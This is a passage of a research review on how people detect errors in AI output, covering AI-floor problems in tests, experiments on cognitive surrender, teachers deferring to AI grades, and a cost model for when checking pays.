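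That figure probably makes the two abilities look more separate than they are, since three questions are a poor measure of what a person can do alone. Among participants who answered six questions alone, the correlation was 0.64, which means the two abilities shared 41% of their variation. Even if the correlation were 0.79, the upper end of that group's interval, about 38% of the variation in ability with AI would be unrelated to ability without it. So the two abilities differ, though by how much is uncertain.

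This result does not isolate checking. Riedl and Weidmann say that ability with AI includes deciding what to ask, writing the prompt, asking for clarification and deciding whether to accept the reply. One participant might get a high κ by writing prompts that produce right answers and accepting them all, while another might write poor prompts and catch the resulting errors.

Riedl and Weidmann also estimated ability with AI separately on questions the AI could solve alone and on questions it could not, and the two estimates correlated at 0.80. They take this as a sign of a single skill that includes checking for errors, but people could also have done well on the second kind of question by prompting the AI into a better answer or by working it out themselves. Another finding counts against equating κ with checking. The part of κ unrelated to people's ability without AI helped them more on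 questions the AI tended to get right, so Riedl and Weidmann conclude that this part can't consist mainly of making up for the AI's failures.

Riedl and Weidmann also looked for a cause, and proposed theory of mind, the capacity to work out what someone else knows and intends. Language models rated how far each participant's prompts took account of what the AI knew and could do. Higher ratings went with better performance when people worked with AI, and this association was stronger than when they worked alone, by 0.65 in the units of the statistical model (95% interval 0.02 to 1.26). The association for people working alone was not reliable, but it was estimated at 0.40 (interval −0.16 to 0.99), so a sizeable one remains possible.

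The ratings also predicted the quality of the AI's replies, whereas ability alone did not. A chatbot's reply depends on what the user writes, so this finding is about how people get good suggestions and provides little evidence about what they do with bad ones. Riedl and Weidmann concede that a well-specified prompt might produce a better reply whether or not its writer was thinking about what the AI knew.

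The people who received fixed advice wrote no prompts, so their results come closer to a test of checking, and those results were poor. On every question the AI got wrong, people who saw its advice were less accurate than people who worked without it. Overall, those who saw the advice achieved only 21% to 38% of the improvement they would have gained by always choosing correctly between the AI's answer and their own.

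### Tests in which candidates may use AI

A test of checking has to let candidates work with real AI output. But if the AI can do a task by itself, a candidate can pass by copying its answer, and the score then measures the AI. Peh and colleagues analyse this problem in detail. They define an item's AI floor as the success rate of the most successful strategy that takes little effort and none of the skill the item is meant to test, such as pasting in the whole task, pasting it in pieces, or passing each new message on to the AI.

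Suppose a share F of candidates at some level of ability can do the human part of an item, and the rest fall back on a cheap strategy that works with probability c. The share who pass is

P = F + (1 − F)c

If 60% of people have the skill (F = 0.6) and half of those without it pass anyway (c = 0.5), 80% pass in total. A higher floor c makes each pass weaker evidence of skill, so the test needs more items. For candidates with an even chance of having the skill, a test with floor c needs (1 + c)/(1 − c) times as many items as one without a floor, which is 1.5 times as many at a floor of 0.2 and three times as many at 0.5.

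Low-effort strategies can earn high scores on checking tasks too. In late October 2026, Peh and colleagues ran about 700 simulated low-effort strategies with a current commercial model. When the task contained a faulty draft and its source, the model corrected every error in all 15 runs. It also noticed conflicting figures in the materials in all ten runs that tested this. A candidate could pass such items without reading anything. Scores on several such items might even correlate well, but only because some candidates knew to paste everything into the chatbot.

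Their solution for checking items is to plant errors, which a program inserts because the model did not state a falsehood in any of the five runs where they told it to. Of the first 16 items, ten resisted plain copying because of the work itself. Only three of these ten held up against every low-effort strategy, and one of the three was a checking item. After revising the items and the marking rules, Peh and colleagues graded 155 runs of plain copying on 12 items, and only one run passed. These results are probably too favourable, since they had revised the items against the same model until copying failed. New items get only five trial runs, and five failures in a row show only that the floor is below 0.45.

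To reach the passing standard on a checking item, candidates must both catch the errors and leave the correct content alone. This rule matters even more for deciding whether checking is a separate skill than it does for fairness. Suppose two people have the same discrimination, a d' of 1, on each of two checking tasks, but one has a threshold of 0.5 and the other a threshold of −0.5. The first catches 50% of the errors on both tasks and the second catches 84%. If researchers counted only catches, the second person would rank higher on both tasks, although the two are equally good at telling errors from correct content. Their false alarm rates, 16% and 50%, show that the second person is merely more suspicious. Researchers should therefore correlate discrimination across tasks rather than catch rates.

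Such a test could eventually supply the missing comparison. It reports checking as a separate competency, and in some of its formats candidates have no AI and are marked only on the prompt they write. But all the evidence so far comes from simulated candidates.

### Questionnaires and performance tests

*Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) reviewed 24 studies of how to measure competent use of generative AI and found no basis for treating self-ratings as a substitute for performance, although asking people how well they check would be much easier than testing them. The review pooled three correlations between people's ratings of their own AI literacy and their scores on AI literacy tests. The pooled correlation was 0.055, with a 95% interval from −0.047 to 0.156.

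The evidence consists of only three correlations, all from one research programme, and the correlation and p-value reported for the largest study, which carries 77% of the weight, are inconsistent with each other. Still, unreliable measurement alone would not explain such a low correlation. In the largest study, the correlation was 0.05 and the performance test had a reliability of 0.71. Even if the self-rating scale had a reliability of only 0.7, the correlation corrected for unreliability would be about 0.07.

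One performance test from the same research programme correlated at 0.58 with another test of knowledge about AI, but at 0.04 with self-ratings. This is evidence of a distinct ability because the test agreed with another test of the same thing and not with a measure of something else. No comparable result exists for checking.

The closest candidate for a separate measure of checking is a 13-item questionnaire by Lau and colleagues, which covers people's verification habits, motivation to understand and reflection on AI use. In studies with 1,341 participants in total, people with higher scores verified claims in more varied ways and judged their truth more accurately in a fact-checking task with a GPT model. Self-report did predict performance here, perhaps because the questions are about what people do rather than how well they do it. But the questionnaire mixes willingness to check with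 ability, and it was compared with only one kind of checking task.

Verí rated how well existing instruments cover "epistemic oversight", which includes checking sources, testing factual support and noticing what is missing. Six of the 20 entries received the top rating, though Verí was the only rater. Four of these rely on self-report, including the questionnaire by Lau and colleagues, and a fifth tests knowledge. Only the sixth, which Bogart and colleagues built for robotics training in the US Navy, scores people on a realistic task. Verí also found no validated test of the full set of skills needed to supervise AI agents, such as limiting their permissions, recovering from faults and obtaining independent evidence that the work is done.

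There is no evidence yet that scores on checking tests predict how many errors people catch at work. Verí proposes collecting samples of people's completed work 30 and 60 days after a test. Peh and colleagues also say that they still need to compare their results with supervisors' judgements of real work. The nearest finding is that scores on a 20-question test of knowledge about generative AI predicted performance on AI-supported tasks better than self-rated proficiency did, but those tasks were part of the study rather than people's jobs.

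### Where competence frameworks place checking

Teachers and employers already use frameworks for AI skills, and these draw the boundaries between skills in different places. *The AI Fluency Framework* (Dakan and Feller, 2025) names four "interconnected" competencies: delegation (choosing what to give to the AI), description (telling it what to do), discernment (assessing what it produces) and diligence (taking responsibility for the result). Checking is separate from prompting in this framework, but it falls under two competencies. Anthropic's *AI Fluency*, a glossary for the framework, puts evaluating the accuracy of an output under discernment and "taking responsibility for verifying" it under diligence. This roughly matches the difference between being able to find errors and being willing to look for them.

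Ribeiro, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Research with AI?*, built a different scheme from the competencies mentioned in 40 articles on AI in scientific research. They grouped these into eight categories, including prompt engineering and "domain expertise and oversight of AI outputs". Expertise and oversight was by far the most frequent, with 123 mentions against 38 for prompt engineering, although the totals count some mentions twice. They combined subject knowledge and checking because the articles treated subject knowledge as a precondition for checking.

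Both frameworks separate checking from prompting, but they differ on whether checking is separate from knowing the subject. These categories show how the frameworks' makers sort skills, but not whether people who have one skill also have another.

### The case that checking is knowledge plus diligence

The opposing view is that there is no general skill of checking, and that finding errors requires only knowledge of the subject and the effort to look. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, gives a version of this argument for university mathematics. Some checks are easy but limited, while others require nearly as much competence as doing the work. A student who can't integrate a function can still check a proposed answer by differentiating it, which is easier. There is usually no such shortcut for a proof, and following every step closely enough to find a gap takes much of the knowledge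 needed to write it.

People who regularly check AI output also stress subject knowledge. For Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work*, an AI interviewer questioned 129 people who had signed up for the company's courses. Of the 62 who named an obstacle to checking, more mentioned a lack of subject expertise than any other obstacle, although the researchers had expected time pressure to come first. The participants were volunteers describing their own habits, so this shows what experienced users find hard but not what causes them to miss errors.

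Diligence matters as well. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals build a statistical model with an AI agent. Three of the eight experts scored zero on questions about what they had just produced, and the experts with low scores had left most of the work to the agent. As the opposing view predicts, expertise did not help people who did not look at the agent's work.

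The view is plausible, and no evidence so far refutes it. Riedl and Weidmann show that people's ability with AI differs from their ability when working alone, but prompting and diligence could account for the difference. Diligence could also explain the stable differences in overreliance.

To test whether checking is a separate skill, researchers would need to give everyone the same faulty suggestions, so that differences in prompting don't affect the results. Ma and colleagues did this in two extra tasks, in which participants without AI improved a flawed plan and evaluated a flawed notebook of code and results. But 20 participants are too few to compare correlations, because an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.77.

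A larger study would score discrimination in several unrelated subjects. It would also test subject knowledge, general ability and prompting, and record how many statements each person checked and for how long. If checking is only knowledge plus diligence, a person's discrimination in contracts should not help predict their discrimination in spreadsheets once the researchers account for knowledge of spreadsheets, general ability and the amount of checking. If it does help, something carries over, such as knowing which statements to check first or how to find a source that does not repeat the error.

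The result would depend on how the researchers define diligence. If it includes choosing the right things to check, the opposing view becomes true by definition, so they would have to measure only how much people check. They could also reduce the role of knowledge by supplying every fact the task requires, as Peh and colleagues do in their test.

Measuring what share of errors people catch at work would be harder, because nobody knows how many errors a real document contains. Researchers would need a second reviewer to find what the first missed, or they would have to plant errors and remove any that remained before the document went out.

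## Why people accept wrong suggestions

Someone who accepts a wrong suggestion may never have formed a view of their own. They may have formed one but trusted the AI more, or suspected a fault but found it too much trouble to flag. Or they may have seen the fault and accepted the suggestion anyway. The remedy depends on the reason, since a reminder to think first won't help someone who has already spotted the error. Researchers have run at least one experiment relevant to each explanation, but no experiment completely isolates the explanation it examines.

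### Accepting an answer before forming one

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and deliberation. Its three experiments used seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions quickly bring a wrong answer to mind. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

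In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o beside each problem. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each about half the time, always with a short rationale. Those with access opened the chat on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

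Participants accepted the AI's wrong answers 79.8% of the time in the first experiment and 73.2% of the time across all three experiments and a small online replication. Summaries of this work also give the pooled rate, rounded to 73%. Both rates cover only problems on which the participant opened the chat. In the remaining pooled cases, participants rejected the wrong answer and either solved the problem (19.7%) or still got it wrong (7.1%).

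Neither figure measures how many errors the chatbot caused, because people often reach the same wrong answers unaided. People who worked alone got 45.8% of the problems right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, so its wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points. People opened the chat on 52.8% of the problems where it was wrong. If the wrong answers did harm only there, they lowered accuracy on those problems by about 27 points. Many people who followed a wrong answer would therefore have got the problem wrong anyway.

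Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%. Their accuracy, averaged over the chatbot's right and wrong answers, was about 51%, only five points higher than for people working alone. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per problem. In the third, one group of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every problem whether they were right. The table shows how often people rejected the chatbot's answers after opening the chat. The last two columns give d' and c, counting each rejection as a flag.

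| Condition | Rejected wrong answers | Rejected right answers | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20.2% | 7.3% | 0.62 | 1.14 |
| Second, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Second, 30 seconds | 27.7% | 32.6% | −0.14 | 0.52 |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Third, pay and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.22 | 0.81 |

The row for the 30-second limit is hard to interpret because answers that ran out of time counted as wrong and may also have counted as rejections. The effect of pay and feedback is clearer. People who received both rejected fewer of the chatbot's right answers, whereas distrust alone would have led them to reject more, so they had probably started working on the problems themselves. Pay and feedback also raised accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2% on the one problem that each participant solved without the chatbot.

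The other participants could therefore probably have judged more of the answers than they did, as we would expect if they had adopted the chatbot's answers without thinking. But even with pay and feedback, people followed more than half of the wrong answers. They got 45.5% of the problems right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% without it.

These experiments don't record what people thought before they opened the chat. If someone had already thought "10 cents" and then read the same answer from the chatbot, it confirmed their view. Agreeing with the answer may even discourage people from checking it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people who agreed with a model's verdict detected fewer errors in its reasoning, although this is only a correlation.

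Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, used questions with no tempting wrong answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. When nothing depended on their answers, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right, and people with AI got 9.2%.

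People with AI also rarely declined to answer. In the first experiment, they declined 6% of the questions, compared with 36% for people without AI. In the experiment that measured confidence, the average was 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without it. The result was similar when the advice appeared automatically.

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the AI displaced right answers they would otherwise have given, on at least 18 of every 100 questions. But participants could consult the AI before writing anything, so the results don't show whether they recalled the right answer and dropped it or never tried to recall it.

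The 9.2% is weak evidence of how people would do with a leading assistant. Marcoccia and colleagues used a model called Step 3.5 Flash, which almost always got these questions wrong, and after the first experiment they showed participants only its recorded wrong answers. When they tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest question but often got the others right. The study therefore measures how people respond to fluent but wrong answers, not how often they will encounter them.

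### Crediting the source with authority

A person can also form a view and then defer to a source that seems to know better. Testing this requires keeping the suggestion the same and changing only its apparent source. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, did so with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise in their own subject, with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10 and a list stating which of the five parts of the answer were correct. The researchers attributed the grade at random to a colleague or an AI system. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, so the suggested grade was too harsh, and others saw work that deserved 2, so it was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own grade.

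When the suggested grade was too harsh, teachers' own grades differed from the fair grade by an average of 1.38 points if the suggestion was labeled as a colleague's and 1.58 points if it was labeled as the AI's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened this gap by 0.30 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the gap under the human label. Without the adjustment, the increase was 0.20 points, or about 14%.

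The label had no significant effect on lenient grades. The estimate was −0.11 points, with an interval from −0.63 to 0.41, so an effect as large as the one for harsh grades remains possible. However, Goulas and colleagues found that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient grades.

The AI label accounts for only a small part of the uncorrected error. The suggested grade was three points too low, and teachers left almost half of that error uncorrected even when they thought the grade came from a colleague. The experiment had no group without a suggested grade, so it can't separate the effect of the suggestion from the teachers' own strictness.

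It is also unclear whether perceived authority explains the effect of the label. After grading, the teachers rated the source's ability, fairness, responsibility and other qualities. Goulas and colleagues attribute about 73% of the effect on harsh grades to perceived ability, arguing that teachers thought the AI more competent and so let its grade stand. But they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's for both harsh and lenient grades. If the AI label lowered perceived ability, their analysis would imply that teachers who thought the source less able corrected it less, which is the opposite of deferring to authority. They call the analysis only suggestive, partly because they collected the ratings after teachers had seen the label.

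Megalokonomou acknowledged the contradiction in an interview for Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*: "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant". The teachers relied on AI grading despite distrusting it. They may have believed that an AI would apply a marking scheme strictly, even if they didn't think it was a good judge of students. This would explain why the label mattered only for harsh grades, but nobody has tested this explanation.

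Trust in AI is also associated with accepting its errors. In the first experiment by Shaw and Nave, the odds of following a wrong answer were about 3.5 times as high for people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants adopted the language model's answer 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time. But the model and the humans wrote their own arguments, so the model may have succeeded more often because it argued better. Across the experiments, the strategy most strongly associated with an adviser's success was flattering the participant, which depends on what the adviser writes rather than on the adviser's authority.

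### The effort of flagging an error

Accepting a suggestion usually takes one click, while rejecting it often means explaining what is wrong or supplying something better. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, varied this effort in an experiment with 2,784 people. Participants checked ten figures, each supposedly extracted by an AI, against tables from corporate reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the figures themselves, imitating errors that language models make in this task.

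The experiment varied three things independently. Half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they flagged an error, while the others only had to flag it. The AI's figures for the first three tables were either all correct or all wrong. Half the participants could win a £0.75 bonus if their accuracy was in the top tenth. Beck and colleagues scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

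| Change to the task | Effect on the last seven tables |
|---|---|
| Typing in the correct value | Fewer flags, more wrong figures accepted, fewer false alarms |
| Three wrong figures at the start | No meaningful effect |
| Bonus for accuracy | No meaningful effect |

Requiring people to type a correction lowered the catch rate, as the effort explanation predicts. But overall accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement (68%) than without it (66%), and there was no difference after adjusting for participants' characteristics in a statistical model. Because four of the seven figures were wrong, accuracy could stay the same only if the false alarm rate fell by more than the catch rate did. The extra work therefore made people less willing to flag figures, with no sign that it made them worse at telling right figures from wrong ones.

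Effort may not be the only reason. People had to find the right value in the table before typing it in, and some who suspected an error may have discovered that the AI's figure was correct. If so, requiring a correction prevented some unfounded flags by making people look harder. Adding a group that had to do an equal amount of unrelated typing after each flag would help separate the two explanations.

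A week before the task, some participants answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. People with more favourable attitudes accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate, even after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Sceptical people caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. Attitudes were the strongest predictor of performance that Beck and colleagues measured, but they had these answers for only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants. The rest performed like the more favourable respondents.

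The sceptics' higher accuracy does not prove that they were better at recognising errors, because suspicion alone would raise accuracy in this task. Four of the seven figures were wrong, so someone who flagged everything would score 57%, and someone who flagged nothing would score 43%.

Not understanding the rules explains many of the missed errors more simply than effort does. Participants caught 82% of mistyped figures, such as those with two digits mixed up, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell. But they caught only 31% of errors that required them to apply the reporting rules, even though a summary of the rules was at the bottom of every screen. People who do not understand why a figure is wrong may accept it however easy it is to flag. Participants also spent about 55 seconds on each figure, whether it was right or wrong, so errors did not generally slow them down.

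### Noticing a fault and letting it stand

People may recognise a fault and still do nothing about it. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports evidence that seems to show this. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos. Twelve experts with teaching experience first scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, without help. They then saw EduPanel's score and reasons for each criterion, rated how far they agreed, and could revise their own score.

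The researchers replaced some of EduPanel's scores with scores at least two points away, and 26 of these planted errors passed their later screening. On average, the experts rated their agreement with the planted errors at 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.85 for EduPanel's correct scores. If we count a rating of 1 or 2 as a flag, the experts caught 44% of the errors with a false alarm rate of 10%, which gives a d' of about 1.13. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those four points off.

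The experts revised only 21% of their own scores when EduPanel's score was a planted error, and 17% when it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a problem without changing their ratings. The design gives this conclusion little support, because the experts could change only their own earlier scores. An expert who gave a video a 4 and then saw a planted score of 1 was right to keep the 4. To find out whether people leave errors uncorrected after noticing them, researchers would have to use EduPanel's score as the final one unless the expert replaced it.

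*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, describes participants who carried on with AI output they could not fully process. They knew it might contain errors but had not found a specific one. Doing little or no checking caused them no problems at first, but it did later. Some who got stuck asked an AI to verify the work, and the models "kept giving similar answers".

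People may leave a fault in place because they don't know how to fix it. In Shaw and Nave's pooled results, people rejected a wrong answer but then gave another wrong one in 7.1% of cases. With a 30-second limit, the share was 13.8%. Participants had nothing to lose by trying their own answer. A programmer who distrusts a block of code but can't write a better one has more reason to keep it.

### Error rates and stakes in the laboratory

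Errors were far more common in these experiments than most users would expect from an assistant they rely on. The chatbot in the reasoning experiments was wrong about half the time, the film advice was almost always wrong, and every grade the Greek teachers saw was wrong. Researchers need many errors to measure efficiently how often people catch them, but the error rate can change how people behave.

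People may catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of how organisations can control AI output, cites research showing that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate. The catch rates from these experiments may therefore overstate the share of errors people would catch when an AI is wrong once in a hundred answers.

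Whether suspicion improves accuracy also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose greater suspicion raises both the share of errors people catch and the share of correct answers they wrongly flag by ten percentage points. In the emissions task, where four of the seven figures were wrong, accuracy would rise by about 1.4 points. With an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, it would fall by 8 points. The advantage sceptics had in the emissions task may therefore disappear or reverse with a more reliable system, at least when a missed error does no more harm than a false alarm.

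The experiments also gave people little reason to care about accuracy. The Greek teachers' reward was a donation of €0.50 to charity, and no real student received the grade. A bonus had no effect in the emissions task, but money did help in the film study, where people in some groups gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. When AI was available, these payments raised the share of right answers by five to seven percentage points, for example from 11% to 16%, and people asked for advice less often.

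Pay had a much larger effect in the third experiment by Shaw and Nave, which combined it with feedback. Feedback probably accounts for much of that effect, because pay alone had little effect in the other two studies, and students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues adjusted to a bad adviser only when they received feedback. The tasks differ too much for this comparison to be conclusive. We also can't tell from payments of a few cents what people would do if an error could get them fired or harm a patient.

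### When acceptance is a mistake

Accepting a wrong suggestion is overreliance by definition, but the decision to accept it may still have been reasonable. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". Someone who can't tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones does best to follow whichever is right more often, the AI or their own judgement. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, someone who copied every chatbot answer would have got about 50% of the problems right, slightly more than the 45.8% people got alone. Copying would therefore have been sensible for the average participant but a bad policy for one who could solve most of the problems.

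Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain their results, because the advice in the film study was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know this, since they never learned the model's name or which answers were right. In the same experiment, people without AI got 28% of the questions right and had an average confidence of about 30%, so they judged their own knowledge well. Someone who knew this little had reason to follow an AI that they expected to be right more than 30% of the time. The participants' mistake may have been a false belief about the AI, which is a failure of calibrated trust.

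That belief still cost people money. In the film experiment that reminded people of the payments before every question, people with AI answered 16% of the questions correctly and 76% incorrectly, declined to answer 8%, and lost an average of 6 cents per question. People without AI answered 27% correctly and 32% incorrectly, declined to answer 41%, and almost broke even.

People can also accept too little. In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher described an experiment in which fact-checkers saw an AI's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers made more mistakes than they would have by accepting its verdict.

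Accepting a wrong suggestion is harder to defend when the evidence against it is easy to find. A ball at 10 cents and a bat at a dollar more add up to $1.20, which takes a few seconds to work out. In the emissions task, the table was on the same screen as the AI's figure. The Greek teachers had the least excuse, since the list in front of them showed which parts of the answer were correct. They could see what the grade should have been without knowing how reliable the AI was.

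Outside the laboratory, some people tolerate errors because they find the tool useful, and accepting output without checking it can be a rational way to save effort. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) describes a small-business owner, Rhonda, who asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors on a short deadline. The chatbot promised it would, but the result almost embarrassed her in front of them. She kept using AI because she felt it had greatly increased what she could do. Another participant said AI could not break his trust because he had never trusted it.

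That error would have harmed mostly Rhonda herself, so she was in a good position to decide whether the tool was worth the risk. But when a teacher saves a moment's effort by leaving a harsh grade uncorrected, the student gets a 5 for work that deserved an 8.

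## When a check is worth its cost

Checking takes time and attention, and some errors do too little harm to be worth finding. People seem to know this. When researchers ask them why they do or don't check an AI's answers, many mention how much the task matters and how long a check would take.

### How often people say they check

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. The sample matched the population on age, gender, race, region and income. About 950 respondents used generative AI at least rarely, and about as many answered an open question on whether, why and how they check its results. Of the 890 usable answers, 75% described checking at least sometimes and 24% rarely or never. Only 13% said they always check.

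A quarter said they compare the results with other sources, usually through a search engine. Others look for bad grammar, an unsuitable tone or a misunderstood prompt, so "checking" can mean very different things. The question was open-ended, so some people who compare sources may not have mentioned it.

Some people who frequently check AI output said they don't trust it, in some cases because it had given them references that did not exist. Others did not want to send a client something wrong. Those who don't check said they use AI only for unimportant things, that they trust it, or that an extra step would defeat the purpose of using it. A few had checked at first and stopped as their trust grew. Another 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues point out that these people will miss errors that look plausible.

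Figures from workplaces vary widely. *This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem* (Cawley, October 2026) reported that "barely any workers" verify what AI tells them. Resume Now's *AI Oversight Gap Report*, based on more than 1,000 employed US adults, found that 35% rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it. Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026) describes a survey of over 400 engineers and engineering students, nearly nine in ten of whom verify outputs before relying on them. By contrast, *Almost half of workers that use AI on the job don't trust it* (Desmarais, 2025) reported that most employees admit to not fact-checking AI results at work. Telangana Today, apparently describing the same global study, put the share at 66%.

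These results conflict less than they seem to. A worker who usually checks may still sometimes use an answer without reading it, and can truthfully report both. Engineers may also have more to lose from a wrong number than the average office worker. But all the figures are self-reported, and people may overstate a habit that sounds responsible. O'Bannon (2026), in *Workplace Trust in AI*, reported that 97% of workers turn to their own judgement or a colleague's before AI, but we can infer little from that about whether they check the AI's output when they do use it.

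### A rule for when to check

How often people check matters less than whether they check the right things. Let p be the chance that a suggestion is wrong, h the catch rate, L the loss from an uncaught error and k the cost of checking. Someone who accepts the suggestion unchecked loses p × L on average. Someone who checks it pays k and still loses p × (1 − h) × L from the errors the check misses. Checking is therefore cheaper when

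p × h × L > k

Suppose a check catches 60% of errors (h = 0.6) and costs $4 of someone's time, and an uncaught error costs $200. If 5% of answers are wrong, a check saves 0.05 × 0.6 × $200 = $6 on average, which is more than it costs. It misses 40% of the errors, so 2% of all answers are still wrong after checking. If the AI improves until only 2% of its answers are wrong, a check saves $2.40 on average, which is less than it costs. Without checks, 2% of the final answers are wrong, the same share as before the AI improved.

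| Wrong answers | Value of a check | Worth checking? | Uncaught errors | Total cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $6.00 | Yes | 2.0% | $8.00 |
| 4% | $4.80 | Yes | 1.6% | $7.20 |
| 3% | $3.60 | No | 3.0% | $6.00 |
| 2% | $2.40 | No | 2.0% | $4.00 |

The total cost falls at every step, but uncaught errors do not always fall. Checking is no longer worthwhile when fewer than about 3.3% of answers are wrong, and once it stops, uncaught errors jump from 1.3% to 3.3%. A better AI can therefore lead to more errors in finished work even when everyone follows the rule correctly. Whoever pays for the checks gains from the improvement, but a customer who receives the errors may be worse off.

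The rule so far leaves out false alarms. If f is the false alarm rate and F is the cost of a false alarm, such as the time spent redoing a correct answer, the condition becomes

p × h × L > k + (1 − p) × f × F

Reader B in the first section had a catch rate of 0.6 and a false alarm rate of 0.1. If a false alarm costs $20 and 5% of answers are wrong, B's false alarms cost $1.90 per answer. Adding that to the $4 check brings the total cost to $5.90, just under the $6 that B's catches are worth. Reader C caught 80% of errors but flagged 40% of the right answers. C's catches are worth $8 per answer, but the false alarms cost $7.60, which leaves only 40 cents to pay for the $4 check. C should accept every answer without checking, or raise the threshold for flagging one.

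False alarms matter more as errors become rarer. B raises about three false alarms for every error caught when 5% of answers are wrong, and about eight when 2% are. If fixing a caught error costs $50, catching it saves only $150, and B's check no longer pays for itself, even when 5% of answers are wrong.

The reasons people gave Kelley and colleagues match three of the four terms in the simple rule. An unimportant task has a low L, trust in the AI implies a low p, and the "extra step" is k. Nobody seems to have mentioned h, the chance that a check would find the error, though some respondents wanted to know how to check quickly.

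Respondents also wanted to know how often the AI is wrong, which is hard to find out. Suppose someone checks 100 answers carefully enough to catch every error, and finds five. The 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. That range includes the break-even rate of 3.3%, so even after 100 careful checks, they could not tell whether routine checks are worthwhile.

People can do better by applying the rule separately to groups of answers with different risks. Reader E, from the section on calibrated trust, could sort 100 answers into 20 doubtful ones, of which 8 were wrong, and 80 safer ones, of which 2 were wrong. With the original numbers and no false alarms, a check is worth $48 on a doubtful answer and $3 on a safer one. Each check costs $4, so E should check only the doubtful answers. Counting both checks and uncaught errors, this costs $1,120 per 100 answers,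 compared with $1,200 for checking everything and $2,000 for checking nothing. But the cheapest policy lets through 5.2 errors on average, while checking everything lets through only 4.

### When the worker and the institution want different things

The rule assumes that the person who does the check also suffers the loss. At work, an employee usually does the checking, while the employer, a client or a patient bears most of the harm. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this situation mathematically. It also models the worker's choice of whether to use the AI at all.

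The worker chooses two numbers between 0 and 1: d, the probability of giving the task to the AI, and s, the effort spent checking what comes back. If the worker detects an error, they redo the task by hand. Let w be the chance that the worker gets the task right alone and a the chance that the AI does. The function φ(s) gives the share of AI errors that the worker detects with effort s. The chance that the task ends well is

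success = (1 − d)w + da + d(1 − a)φ(s)w

The three terms cover work done by hand, AI output that was right, and AI errors that the worker found and successfully redid. Let C be the cost of doing the task by hand and V(s) the cost of checking. If running the AI is free, the worker's total cost is

cost = (1 − d)C + d[V(s) + (1 − a)φ(s)C]

The worker gains b from a success, loses l from a failure and pays the cost, and chooses d and s to get the best result on average. For delegated work, the gain from checking with effort s is

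(1 − a)[(b + l)w − C]φ(s) − V(s)

This is the earlier rule in another form, except that the worker can now choose how thorough to be. The AI's error rate (1 − a) replaces p, φ(s) replaces h, and V(s) replaces k. The bracketed term is the loss avoided by catching an error, after allowing for failed repairs and the work of redoing the task.

The institution has its own gains and losses, and counts only part of the worker's effort as a cost. In Huang and colleagues' illustrative example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution, which counts 30% of the worker's costs. The worker gets 75% of tasks right and the AI gets 65%. A worker with checking ability α who spends effort s on checking detects a share 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs) of the AI's errors, at a cost of s. The numbers below are calculated from this example.

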